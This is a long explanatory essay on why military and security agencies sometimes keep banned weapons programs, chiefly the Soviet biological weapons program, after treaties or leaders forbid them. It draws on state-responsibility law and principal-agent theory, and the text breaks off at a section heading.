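# Treaty Violations Sustained by Military and Security Institutions Beyond Their Leaders' Intent

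## What does it mean for a state institution to break a treaty against its leader's wishes?

Heads of government or their ministers sign arms control treaties, which bind the state. The military services, ministries, intelligence bodies and state laboratories that make the weapons then have to stop, but they have sometimes carried on. Some had secret orders to do so from the leader (the head of state or government, and the few colleagues who can give binding orders). In other cases the leader never ordered the work, did not fully know about it, or had told the agency to stop.

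In 1990 the United States and Britain privately accused the Soviet Union of running a large biological weapons program, eighteen years after it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran many of the program's laboratories, wrote most of the official denial. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior officer in the program who later emigrated and became Ken Alibek, took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, for signature. Karpov signed it after telling him, as Alibek recalls in *Biohazard*, that "none of what's written here is true".

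Outsiders could not tell who in Moscow was deceiving whom. When the two ambassadors took the accusation to Anatoly Chernyaev, foreign policy adviser to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, he offered three possibilities, according to Alibek's second-hand account: the information was wrong, Gorbachev knew but had not told him, or neither of them knew.

### Four treaties and how parties check them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological weapons. It has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty has no inspectors because American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program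 of the Soviet Union*). A party that suspects cheating can only seek consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Governments were still negotiating over verification in September 2026, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and the United States left it in 2002. The treaty limited each side's defences against long-range missiles so that they could not cover its whole territory. It also banned some preparations for a larger defence. According to NTI's summary, neither side could give its other missiles or radars an anti-missile role, and each had to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence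 to check the other's compliance, without on-site inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids parties to make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. On paper, its checks are the strongest of the four. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists government declarations, routine inspections of declared sites, challenge inspections on request, and investigations of alleged use, all run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The challenge inspection best suits a hidden site, and member states have repeatedly asked the organisation to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). But *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

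The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its parties to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises to pass them on. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the non-nuclear parties keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and the agency's board can find a state in breach, as it has with Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists that finding among the disputes at that year's failed conference. After such a finding, enforcement falls to the Security Council. The IAEA voted in September 2026 to refer Iran's case to the Council, according to the Xinhua report *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026).

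Verification under the chemical and nuclear treaties starts from what a government declares, and a government can only declare what it knows about. If an agency hides a store of nerve agent from ministers, the ministers can sign a false declaration in good faith. OPCW (2026) describes a January 2026 visit to a Syrian military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. An inspector who finds such a store learns that the declaration was wrong, but the treaties provide very little for finding out whether the people who signed it were lying.

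### Who answers for the breach

The state is legally responsible for the breach, no matter which of its officials lied. The usual reference is the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their function or rank, so it covers a weapons directorate as well as a president. Under Article 7, when an organ acts in its official capacity, its conduct is still the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

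The rule grew out of disputes unrelated to arms control. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and used means that status gave them. Spain's government had already defended such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that outsiders would otherwise mostly have no way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. A government that suspects a secret weapons laboratory abroad faces much the same difficulty.

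Article 7 determines only whose act it was. Whether the act was a breach depends on the treaty. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit *and prevent* the banned activities on its territory. If a state's laboratories deceive its leader and produce the weapons, the state therefore commits two breaches, the production and the failure to prevent it. Under the Commission's articles, a continuing breach lasts as long as the activity does, and the state must end it. The state probably could not excuse itself by arguing that its generals were out of control. The articles excuse a state when an irresistible force makes compliance materially impossible, but not when the state's own conduct caused the situation, and the generals' conduct counts as the state's own.

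Other parties may respond with countermeasures without finding out who ordered the violation. They do this by suspending some of their own obligations toward the offending state, in proportion to the injury, to induce it to comply.

In practice, other governments usually want to know whether the leader ordered the violation, because the sensible response depends on it. Threats may change the mind of a leader who ordered it, but they may only further weaken one whose army ignores him. A former official of the first Bush administration told Alibek that the Americans and British kept their 1990 accusation quiet partly because they feared a public quarrel might hurt Gorbachev and the rest of arms control. They also believed that private pressure would be enough to end the program. By Alibek's account, this approach gave the program more time, and the work went on for two more years.

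### Ordered, tolerated, concealed, defied

Three facts separate the kinds of violation: what the leader knew, what the leader ordered, and what the leader could enforce.

| Kind of violation | What the leader knew | What the leader ordered | What the leader could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The essentials | The work, or its continuation | An end to it, at any time |
| Tolerated | The essentials, or enough to ask | No effective stop | Usually an end to it, at a political price |
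| Concealed | Nothing, or a version without the important parts | Nothing, or something based on a false picture | Little, until the truth came out |
| Defied order | Enough to demand a stop | A stop | Less than the order required |

An **ordered violation** is one that the *current* leader commanded or approved. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This case is about as clear as they get, but it is not evidence that Brezhnev's successors, who inherited the program, also ordered the violation. Showing that would require a new approval from each of them, such as a signature on a new five-year plan, and some reason to think the signer understood what the plan covered.

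In a **tolerated violation**, the leader knows of the breach, or could easily learn of it, and does not stop it. Without the words "could easily learn", any leader could avoid the category by not asking. (Lawyers use a similar idea when unauthorised conduct is systematic or recurrent, holding that the state knew or ought to have known.) A harder case is a leader who knows, wants the work to end, and gives no order because he expects the military to ignore it. He tolerates the violation under this definition, but his position is very different from that of a leader who is pleased to have the weapons. One can tell them apart by asking whether an order to stop would have led to a few dismissals or to a coup.

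A **concealed violation** is one that the agency hides from its own leader, either wholly or in its important parts. Leaders must rarely be wholly ignorant of a large program, so most disputes will be over which parts count as important. A workable test is whether the leader could have recognised a breach using only what the agency told him. For example, an agency may truthfully tell him that an institute studies anthrax to make vaccines, but he would not know from this that the institute is also preparing anthrax for bombs. Such work, which can serve both permitted and prohibited ends, is called dual-use.

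Agencies can keep such secrets by splitting them up, a practice known as compartmentation. Biopreparat told the general public that its institutes were civilian, and told people with some clearance that the research was defensive. Only a small group learned that its purpose was offensive. At Vector, Biopreparat's virology institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know this, though many others presumably guessed. According to Alibek, only four members of the senior leadership, including Gorbachev, were fully aware of the program.

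A **defied order** is a breach that continues after the leader has told the agency to end it. The order has to be specific enough to disobey. If the leader only tells a laboratory to "observe our treaty obligations," its staff can decide that their work is defensive and carry on, and this does not show that they would disobey a specific order. Enforcement depends on whether the leader can dismiss the people in charge, cut off their money, and send someone he trusts to inspect the buildings. If he can do these things but does not after learning that the work continues, the defied order has become a tolerated violation.

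A single program can pass through several of these categories even if its scientists' daily work stays the same. The Soviet program first violated the treaty in 1975, on Brezhnev's orders. Under Gorbachev it looks like a mixture. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev knew that a program existed and denied it to foreign leaders, while his military officials habitually lied to him. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, promised to abolish the program and dismiss the officials who had run it. He dismissed none of them, and American and British officials concluded that September that the work was continuing. Whether the program was a rogue operation therefore depends on the date, and sometimes on the facility.

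### Evidence about who knew

Internal memoranda are usually the best evidence, because their writers did not expect foreigners to read them, but officials also use memoranda to mislead each other. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) presents papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, had collected. They include a letter dated 15 May 1990 in which Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, described the biological weapons program to Gorbachev at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman finds the letter very selective and takes it as a sign that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to the world. Although the letter is good evidence that Gorbachev had learned something about the program by that date, it is poor evidence that he knew the truth.

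An internal paper can be a draft of a lie. *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990) is a Soviet draft of what Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze would tell the American secretary of state in August 1990. It states flatly that the Soviet Union has no biological weapons. A historian who found only that page in an archive might conclude that the foreign ministry believed the claim.

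Budgets are harder to fake over many years, and money that keeps flowing after a program's supposed end is difficult to explain away. They are much weaker evidence of what a leader knew. In its own papers, the Politburo called the biological program "Special Problems", and a leader who approves funds under that name, or for a civilian microbiology institute, may or may not know what the money is for. A falling budget is also ambiguous, since the agency may have obeyed or the state may just have been running out of money.

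Defectors supply information that documents leave out. The 1990 accusation rested on one defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute and fled to Britain in October 1989. But compartmentation limits what defectors know, as it does for everyone else. Alibek and his colleagues were reassured that Pasechnik had not worked on weapons production and would know much of it only by hearsay. Alibek's own testimony has the same weakness. A member of the team that investigated the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk wrote in a letter in The New York Review of Books that Alibek's account of it rested on rumour and a conversation with a colleague.

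People also misremember dates. In Alibek's book, the reply to the Western protest was in draft by February 1990, but Leitenberg dates the protest itself to mid-March, and the documents Hoffman presents date it to 14 May. Karpov may still have said what Alibek remembers, but these discrepancies make a memoir a weak guide to the sequence of events, which is most of what one needs to establish what a leader knew when he gave, or failed to give, an order.

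Later confessions come from people with reputations to protect. Yeltsin was under American pressure, by Leitenberg's account, when he publicly admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, and his admission mostly concerned what his predecessors had done. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze mentioned only "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here". A former leader who says that the military deceived him may be right, but he would have reason to say so even if it were false. The lack of a written order doesn't settle the matter either. Some governments practise plausible deniability, arranging their affairs so that the leader can credibly claim not to have known. Their archives would contain no order even if the leader had given one.

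## Why would an agency keep a banned program after the leader wants it ended?

A leader who wants to close a weapons program has to rely on the people who run it. They know which buildings matter, where the stocks are and who could restart the work, and they may prefer to carry on. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about what is being done and wants something different.

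Most of the theory comes from American political scientists explaining ordinary, lawful policy in Washington. Gregory Koblentz, who wrote about biological weapons, is the exception. Only some of the theory applies well to a secret laboratory.

### Routines that outlast a decision

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in a 1969 article and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In one of his three models, a government is a loose alliance of organisations. Leaders face too many problems to handle themselves, so they divide the problems among these organisations. Each organisation recruits and promotes people who suit its work and collects the information that work requires, and over the years its staff come to see their own task as the important one. Hundreds of people can only act together by following standard procedures, which change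 slowly. Each year's budget starts from the previous year's. When leaders decide something, they are mostly choosing among things that organisations already know how to do.

Allison concluded from this that the best guess about what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. He added that organisations continue programs long after the costs exceed the benefits, and resist instructions that conflict with their existing goals.

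An agency can keep a banned program after the leader wants it ended even if nobody is disloyal. In March 1940 General George Marshall asked for a branch within G-2, the US Army's intelligence staff, to evaluate intelligence. G-2 added staff but assigned most of them to its existing work. In October 1962 officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected missiles. The plane did not fly until ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force spent days disputing whose pilot should fly it.

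Allison also applied the model to arms control. He thought the Soviet anti-missile system had come largely from one organisation, the air defence forces, continuing its usual work. He wrote that Soviet leaders would have to interfere with that organisation's routines if negotiations were to limit such systems. By the same reasoning, a weapons laboratory would carry on after a treaty with the same staff and budget lines until somebody changed those directly. Allison expected dramatic change only after an undeniable failure, when outsiders demanded it and new people replaced some of the existing staff.

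Other theorists have strongly criticized Allison's model. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of all three of his models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". Allison described his propositions as tendencies, which limits their use here because a tendency to continue fits a program that lasts two more years as well as one that lasts twenty. Inertia also explains concealment poorly, because drafting false declarations and moving equipment before a visit take effort, and staff need a motive to do them.

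### How officials avoid carrying out an order

According to *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, officials don't give up their personal and organisational interests, or their convictions about what the country needs, when the president decides against them. Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon under President Lyndon Johnson, wrote the book with Priscilla Clapp and Arnold Kanter. In their account, a presidential decision "simply opens a new round of maneuvers". Officials who lost the argument can delay, take their case to Congress or to a foreign government, threaten to resign, or make a cosmetic change and present it as compliance.

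*Trump at (Bureaucratic) War* (Mannes, Guy and colleagues, 2022) applies this list to President Donald Trump's December 2018 order to John Bolton, his national security adviser, to plan the withdrawal of all of the roughly 2,000 American troops in Syria within 30 days. Trump's senior advisers opposed the withdrawal. They met at the Pentagon rather than the White House to avoid attention and agreed to contact allied governments, some of which then complained to the White House. Trump announced the withdrawal the next day, and the Pentagon declined to provide anyone to defend it in public.

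The Turkish military then asked for talks on coordination, which Bolton welcomed because they would take time. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed an international force to monitor north-eastern Syria. In February 2019 Trump accepted that some Americans had to stay for the force to work. Little came of the force, but the American troops stayed. Trump ordered them out again that October. The defence secretary then suggested to him that they could protect the oil, and a contingent remained.

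This is good evidence that senior officials can weaken a clear order from a president who has full authority to give it. It is weaker evidence of outright defiance, since Trump agreed to the exceptions when advisers proposed them. The account relies heavily on Bolton's memoir. Mannes and colleagues also describe a president with no experience of government who seldom followed up on his instructions, so a more experienced leader might have done better. But Trump could at least find out whether the troops were still in Syria, while a leader who orders a laboratory to stop growing anthrax may have no comparable way to check.

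Halperin thought a president's success depends on how much time he spends on the matter and how much control he has over the people involved. A president's control weakens as more people have to cooperate and as they work further from Washington. Shutting down a weapons complex with dozens of remote sites and stocks to destroy is close to the hardest case. Cancelling a planned test at one site should be much easier.

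Partial compliance is harder to notice than delay. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a later edition of Halperin's book, describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a light anti-missile system against China in September 1967 and warned in the same speech against letting it grow into a heavy system against the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs described it as the beginning of the heavy system, and the first construction looked no different from work meant to protect American cities from a large Russian attack. No treaty yet limited such systems. But a leader who forbids weapons and permits defensive research gives an agency a similar opening, because its managers can choose permitted projects that a weapon would also require.

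### Monitoring and punishment

Halperin's officials seem to get away with a great deal, yet soldiers and civil servants mostly obey. Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, explains military obedience by treating civilian leaders as principals and officers as agents. He argues that officers weigh up whether civilians will catch and punish them for disobeying. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises the theory, an agent is either "working" (doing what the principal wants) or "shirking", and the principal has to choose how intrusively to monitor. The more resources monitoring takes, the less of it the principal is likely to do.

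In a simplified form, disobedience pays when

G > d × p × L

where G is what the agency gains by continuing, d is the chance that the leader finds out, p is the chance that he punishes the agency once he knows, and L is what the punishment would cost it. Suppose the leader has an even chance of discovering the work but would act on the discovery only one time in five. The product of the two is 0.1, so the punishment has to hurt ten times as much as the program is worth. Perfect inspections would bring that down to five times. If everybody knows that the leader will never dismiss a general, then p is zero and inspections deter nobody.

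This account predicts the most disobedience where monitoring is difficult and the leader is politically weak. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War with Colin Powell, who obstructed President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They consider both generals plainly insubordinate. President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur, while Clinton accepted a compromise and left Powell in his post. Both presidents knew what their generals were doing, so the difference in outcome must come from their willingness to punish.

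Better monitoring may also change how officers resist. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that when officers see their autonomy disappearing, they bargain tacitly over how much the president will commit to a crisis. If weapons agencies behave the same way, an agency that expects to be unable to hide a banned program will argue for exemptions while diplomats are still drafting the treaty. This would be better for the leader, who would at least know what the agency wanted.

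The calculation leaves out what officers believe is right. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, keeps Feaver's framework but adds the culture of each military service as a cause of its behaviour. Culture can make officers more or less likely to keep a banned program, though the theory does not estimate how many officers it affects in each way. Officers who take pride in obeying civilians may stop a program that nobody would ever have found. Others, convinced that the rival country is cheating, might accept a serious risk of prison to keep their own country's weapons.

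### Secrecy and the biological laboratory

Koblentz's work explains why the chance of discovery should be especially low for biological weapons, which depend on surprise. A defender who knows which disease to expect can prepare hospitals and stock vaccines and drugs, so the attacker has a military reason for secrecy as well as a legal one. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that this intense secrecy impedes both civilian control of the programs and verification by other countries. His doctoral dissertation, also called *Pathogens as weapons*, adds that without supervision, program managers turn to abuse and corruption, and the state finds it harder to keep its international agreements.

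Secrecy can shut out a leader's own advisers. In 1961 the CIA wanted President John F. Kennedy to approve an invasion of Cuba by refugees, a plan it had begun under his predecessor. According to *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972), CIA director Allen Dulles and his assistant Richard Bissell stressed how sensitive the plan was, which persuaded Kennedy to exclude most of the experts at the State Department and the CIA. They took every paper away with them after meetings, so nobody could analyse their case afterwards. They assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the refugees could escape to the nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. But less than a third of the force had any guerrilla training, and a nearly impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains.

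Kennedy had authorised this operation, so it isn't a case of defiance. But the same technique would work for an agency that wanted to continue a program. The people who know enough to contradict its managers have no clearance, and the people with clearance depend on the managers for their facts. (Soviet compartmentation took this further than most.)

In an article for the website Rorotoko about his later book *Living Weapons*, Koblentz argues that dual-use technology hinders oversight by a government's own civilians as well as verification by outsiders.

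If Koblentz is right, leaders should lose control of biological programs more often than of nuclear ones, which need larger and more conspicuous plants. But secrecy is poor evidence of lost control in any single case, because a leader who wants plausible deniability would restrict clearances in the same way.

### How long agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, using a selection that he admitted was biased. Only 27 of the earlier group, about 15 percent, had disappeared, an average survival rate of roughly 99.7 percent a year. Kaufman argued that many agencies last because they are established by statute, so a president can't abolish them alone, and the legislators who oversee them tend to protect them. He added that the groups they serve lobby for them and their employees want to keep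 their jobs. A secret weapons laboratory has no public clientele to lobby for it, but it also has few public critics.

Later research found agencies less durable. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports political scientist David Lewis's finding that small agencies, and those a president created by executive order, are more likely to close. The number of closures more than doubles in wartime. Agencies are also at greater risk under a president from the party opposed to their founder's. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) used American data from 1946 to 1997 and found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts work. A weapons directorate that has existed for decades is long past that peak.

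These studies count organisations, so they are only a rough guide to what happens to programs. An agency can survive after dropping a program, and a program can continue after its agency closes. The Wilson Quarterly notes that many of the agencies that disappeared passed their functions to others. The Council on Economic Policy, for instance, was created in 1973 and became part of a new Economic Policy Board a year later. Similarly, a leader who abolishes a weapons directorate may not have ended its work if its scientists move to another ministry.

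### A worked example with time horizons

If agencies usually outlast leaders, the two may disagree about a program even when they agree about what it will produce, because they count gains and losses over different lengths of time. The numbers below are illustrative.

A program costs 30 now and will pay 100 in year 8, when the weapon is ready. The leader has a 0.80 chance each year of staying in office, and cares only about gains that arrive while he is there. He also applies a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a gain loses 5 percent of its value for each year he has to wait. Today the payoff is therefore worth

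100 × (0.80 × 0.95)⁸ = 100 × 0.76⁸ ≈ 11

to him. The agency uses the same discount factor but has a 0.98 chance of surviving each year:

100 × (0.98 × 0.95)⁸ = 100 × 0.931⁸ ≈ 56

The leader would lose 30 and gain only 11 by continuing the program, so he stops. The agency expects a net gain of 26 and continues. Using Kaufman's survival rate instead of 0.98 raises the agency's net gain to about 65.

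The leader and the agency disagree only if the weapon would take 5 to 16 years to be ready. Both would want to continue if it were ready sooner and to stop if it took longer. On these assumptions, an agency is most tempted to defy its leader over projects that take longer than a term of office but not longer than a career.

Fear of punishment can lead the agency to end the program. Suppose there is an even chance that the program will be exposed in year 12 and the agency will lose 150, an expected loss of 75. Discounted in the same way, that is equivalent to a loss of about 32 for the agency today, which is more than its profit of 26, so it stops. For the leader, the same loss would be equivalent to less than 3 today, because he will probably have left office by then.

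A laboratory director, however, may care more about his own career than about his agency. Suppose he has a 0.85 chance of keeping his post each year. If he gains only when the weapon is finished, that prospect is worth 18 to him, which is too little to make him defy the leader. But a running program also brings him rank, staff and money. If those are worth 10 a year to him for eight years, they add about 34, and he continues the program.

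| Who decides | Yearly chance of staying | Value today of the gains | Left after the cost of 30 and any penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.80 | 11 | −19 | Stop |
| Agency | 0.98 | 56 | +26 | Continue |
| Agency that expects to lose 75 in year 12 | 0.98 | 56 | −5 | Stop |
| Director who gains only from the finished weapon | 0.85 | 18 | −12 | Stop |
| Director who also gains 10 a year from the work | 0.85 | 52 | +22 | Continue |

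The director's yearly gains alone total more than 30, so he would continue the program even if he thought the weapon would never work. He isn't spending his own money, so the cost probably matters less to him than the table's figures suggest.

The assumption that the leader values the payoff only if he is still in office is more questionable. If he cares about what happens to the country after he leaves, his chance of staying in office no longer affects the calculation. The payoff is then worth 66 to him, more than it is to the agency, and he would want to continue. A leader who wants to close a banned program has often concluded that it harms the country, so he disagrees with the agency about the payoff of 100 rather than about time. Different time horizons can cause a conflict between a leader and an agency, but many conflicts can be explained without them.

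### Agencies that resist new weapons

Armed services often turn down weapons that their political leaders want them to have. Allison notes that the US Navy rejected the F-111B, an aircraft McNamara tried to impose on it. Soldiers have particular reasons to dislike biological weapons, whose effects Koblentz describes as delayed, variable and hard to predict. Cases like these are evidence against the idea that agencies simply want more weapons.

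But Allison's model assumes only that organisations defend what they already do, which fits both the US Air Force's constant search for new manned bombers and the Navy's refusal. Resistance to a ban therefore depends on whether the program has an organisation of its own. An army that runs a small germ laboratory as a sideline may be glad to be rid of it, but a directorate that exists only to make biological weapons has nothing else to defend. The objection thus narrows the theory to the claim that agencies should resist closing an established program with its own staff much more than a ban on something nobody has started.

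### Long horizons that favour compliance

An agency that expects to last for decades might well be more cautious about a banned program than its leader, because the agency expects to still exist when the secret comes out, while the leader can hope to be gone by then. Secrets become harder to keep as staff retire, quarrel or defect. Even if the chance of exposure stayed at 5 percent each year, the total risk would be about 34 percent over eight years and 64 percent over twenty.

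This argument is sound within limits, and the penalty in year 12 worked this way. But it holds only if the penalty falls on the agency, because sanctions on the whole country may barely touch a laboratory. It also requires somebody inside the agency to care about its distant future, and a director who will retire in six years may not. Long horizons make an agency more sensitive to future rewards as well as future punishments, and the theory does not determine which will be larger.

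### The power of the budget

A third criticism is that the theory understates leaders' power. Leaders control appointments and money, including the salaries that laboratories need to keep running. Ingber (2018), writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that critics and admirers of bureaucratic resistance both overestimate how freely officials can act, and calls the bureaucracy "neither all-powerful nor unaccountable". Allison's own framework allows for this kind of control. According to a summary in Penn State World Campus' *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, leaders can redirect an organisation over time by working on its personnel, rewards, information and budgets, but most don't hold office long enough.

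How much control of the budget helps a leader end a banned program depends on the program's size. Figures collected by Koblentz suggest that a simple plant able to produce biological agents costs about $10 million, a nerve agent plant tens of millions, and a plant for nuclear material hundreds of millions. In 1999 an American defence agency built a small facility capable of producing biological agents for $1.6 million. A finance minister should notice a secret uranium plant, but he could easily miss a few million dollars in the budget of a vaccine institute. If he asked about the money, the people hiding the program would be the ones answering. The principal-agent problem therefore remains, because the leader can cut the money but needs the agency to tell him which money to cut. He can avoid this by closing the whole institute, but he would lose the vaccines too.

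A shortage of money doesn't reliably end a banned program either. Carpenter found that American agencies were less likely to close when deficits were high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. Some leaders bypass a bureaucracy they distrust. Tallo, who compared leaders in India, the United States and Turkey, says Richard Nixon did this in foreign policy. Bypassing the bureaucracy can work for diplomacy, but it is much less useful for dismantling a laboratory, because the leader needs people who know what is in the freezers.

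DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, suggested giving agencies incentives to consider closing things down. In the worked example, the agency expects a profit of 26 from continuing the program, so the leader could persuade it to stop by offering permitted work worth 27 to it on condition that the program ends. The leader would still need a way to check that the agency hadn't taken the offer and kept the program.

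## Did Gorbachev know about the Soviet biological weapons program, and could he have stopped it?

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and inherited the largest biological weapons program in the world. Over the next six years he agreed to deep cuts in Soviet missiles and tanks, often over his generals' objections, but the biological program continued after he left office. He misled Western leaders about it in 1990 and 1991. Historians disagree about how much he knew before then, and whether he could have closed the program is even less certain.

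### How Brezhnev came to approve it

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stagnated. Some Defence Ministry officials thought it solved no problems and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits two men with rescuing it: the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the program for many years.

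Ovchinnikov mainly wanted to rebuild Soviet biology. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and his followers had driven geneticists out of their posts and some into prison. Soviet laboratories had fallen far behind just as Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that promising a weapon was the quickest way to get money. In 1970 or early 1971 he sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country's defence required biological weapons made with the new techniques. Pasechnik, the source for this, never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

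In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, adding, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support". But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their history of the program named Ovchinnikov as the man who won over the leadership, and several thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

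Smirnov had to persuade the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov persuaded them by arguing that the United States had only pretended to end its own program in 1969 and had moved the work to companies and universities. An American deception operation may have encouraged Moscow to believe this. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for new weapons, and few people had the information to contradict it.

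Brezhnev probably contributed little to the decision. A senior General Staff officer, Andrian Danilevich, recalled that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to his defence minister. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff made the real decision. Once officials knew that Brezhnev favoured modern biology, they carried out his wishes without asking questions. A top-secret edict of 1971 created Biopreparat.

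The violation therefore began on orders, but the people who stood to run the program had proposed it and supplied the intelligence that justified it. Some of this account is educated guesswork, because the decision papers are still secret and the scientists who talked lacked the clearances to know what the generals and politicians had discussed.

### Forty to fifty sites and two cover stories

The General Staff's 15th Directorate ran the military side of the program. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet arms production, oversaw the work, and Zilinskas considers the commission crucial to the program's survival. Biopreparat ran nominally civilian institutes, and the agriculture and health ministries had their own laboratories. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities altogether, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

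Seven or eight of the plants were meant for wartime, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tons of anthrax in eight months, according to Hoffman's lecture slides for his book *The Dead Hand*, which share its title (Hoffman, 2011). The Soviet Union could therefore have destroyed all its biological bombs and lost rather little. Alibek estimated that as long as the institutes kept their strains, the program could return to full capacity in only three or four months.

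Biopreparat had two cover stories, one civilian and one defensive, which staff called "legends". About 15 percent of the work at its institutes was civilian, which made the civilian legend believable. The few people who officially knew the truth held "F clearance". KGB officers kept the documents at each institute and told the scientists that the Americans were doing the same work. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force but did not print the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them.

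According to Zilinskas, the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Even within the General Staff, probably only a few people knew about it.

Leitenberg has never established what the weapons were for. The bombers that carried them could not reach the continental United States, and he found no evidence of a long-range missile warhead. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which reports a talk by Leitenberg, considers whether scientists and generals kept the program alive simply to keep their funding. He finds the idea appealing but unconvincing. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, finds it hard to believe that such a massive program had such limited military capabilities, and attributes most of the gaps in the history to continuing Russian secrecy. If the weapons had a purpose that the scientists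 never learned, the program looks less like a bureaucracy running itself.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, according to the National Security Archive. A military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats accused the Americans of harming the treaty or destroying détente. *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, a memorandum from October 1986, summarises émigré reports that an accident during illegal weapons work had released a plume of spores.

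Soviet officials continued to tell the story under Gorbachev, including to audiences in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988. In 1986, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency's report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused Moscow of running an offensive program. Gorbachev therefore had reason to ask what his army was doing in Sverdlovsk.

Gorbachev also had grounds to dismiss the American accusation. The two governments often accused each other, and Britain, America's closest ally, was more cautious. On 28 November 1986, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had "no conclusive evidence" of a Soviet breach (UK Parliament, *Biological and Toxic Weapons Convention*). The previous month, American scientists had met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss controlling biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1986). Their host was the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov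 had directed. Its later director has named it as one of the institutes that carried out the secret decrees behind the program.

### The Politburo's plan of November 1986

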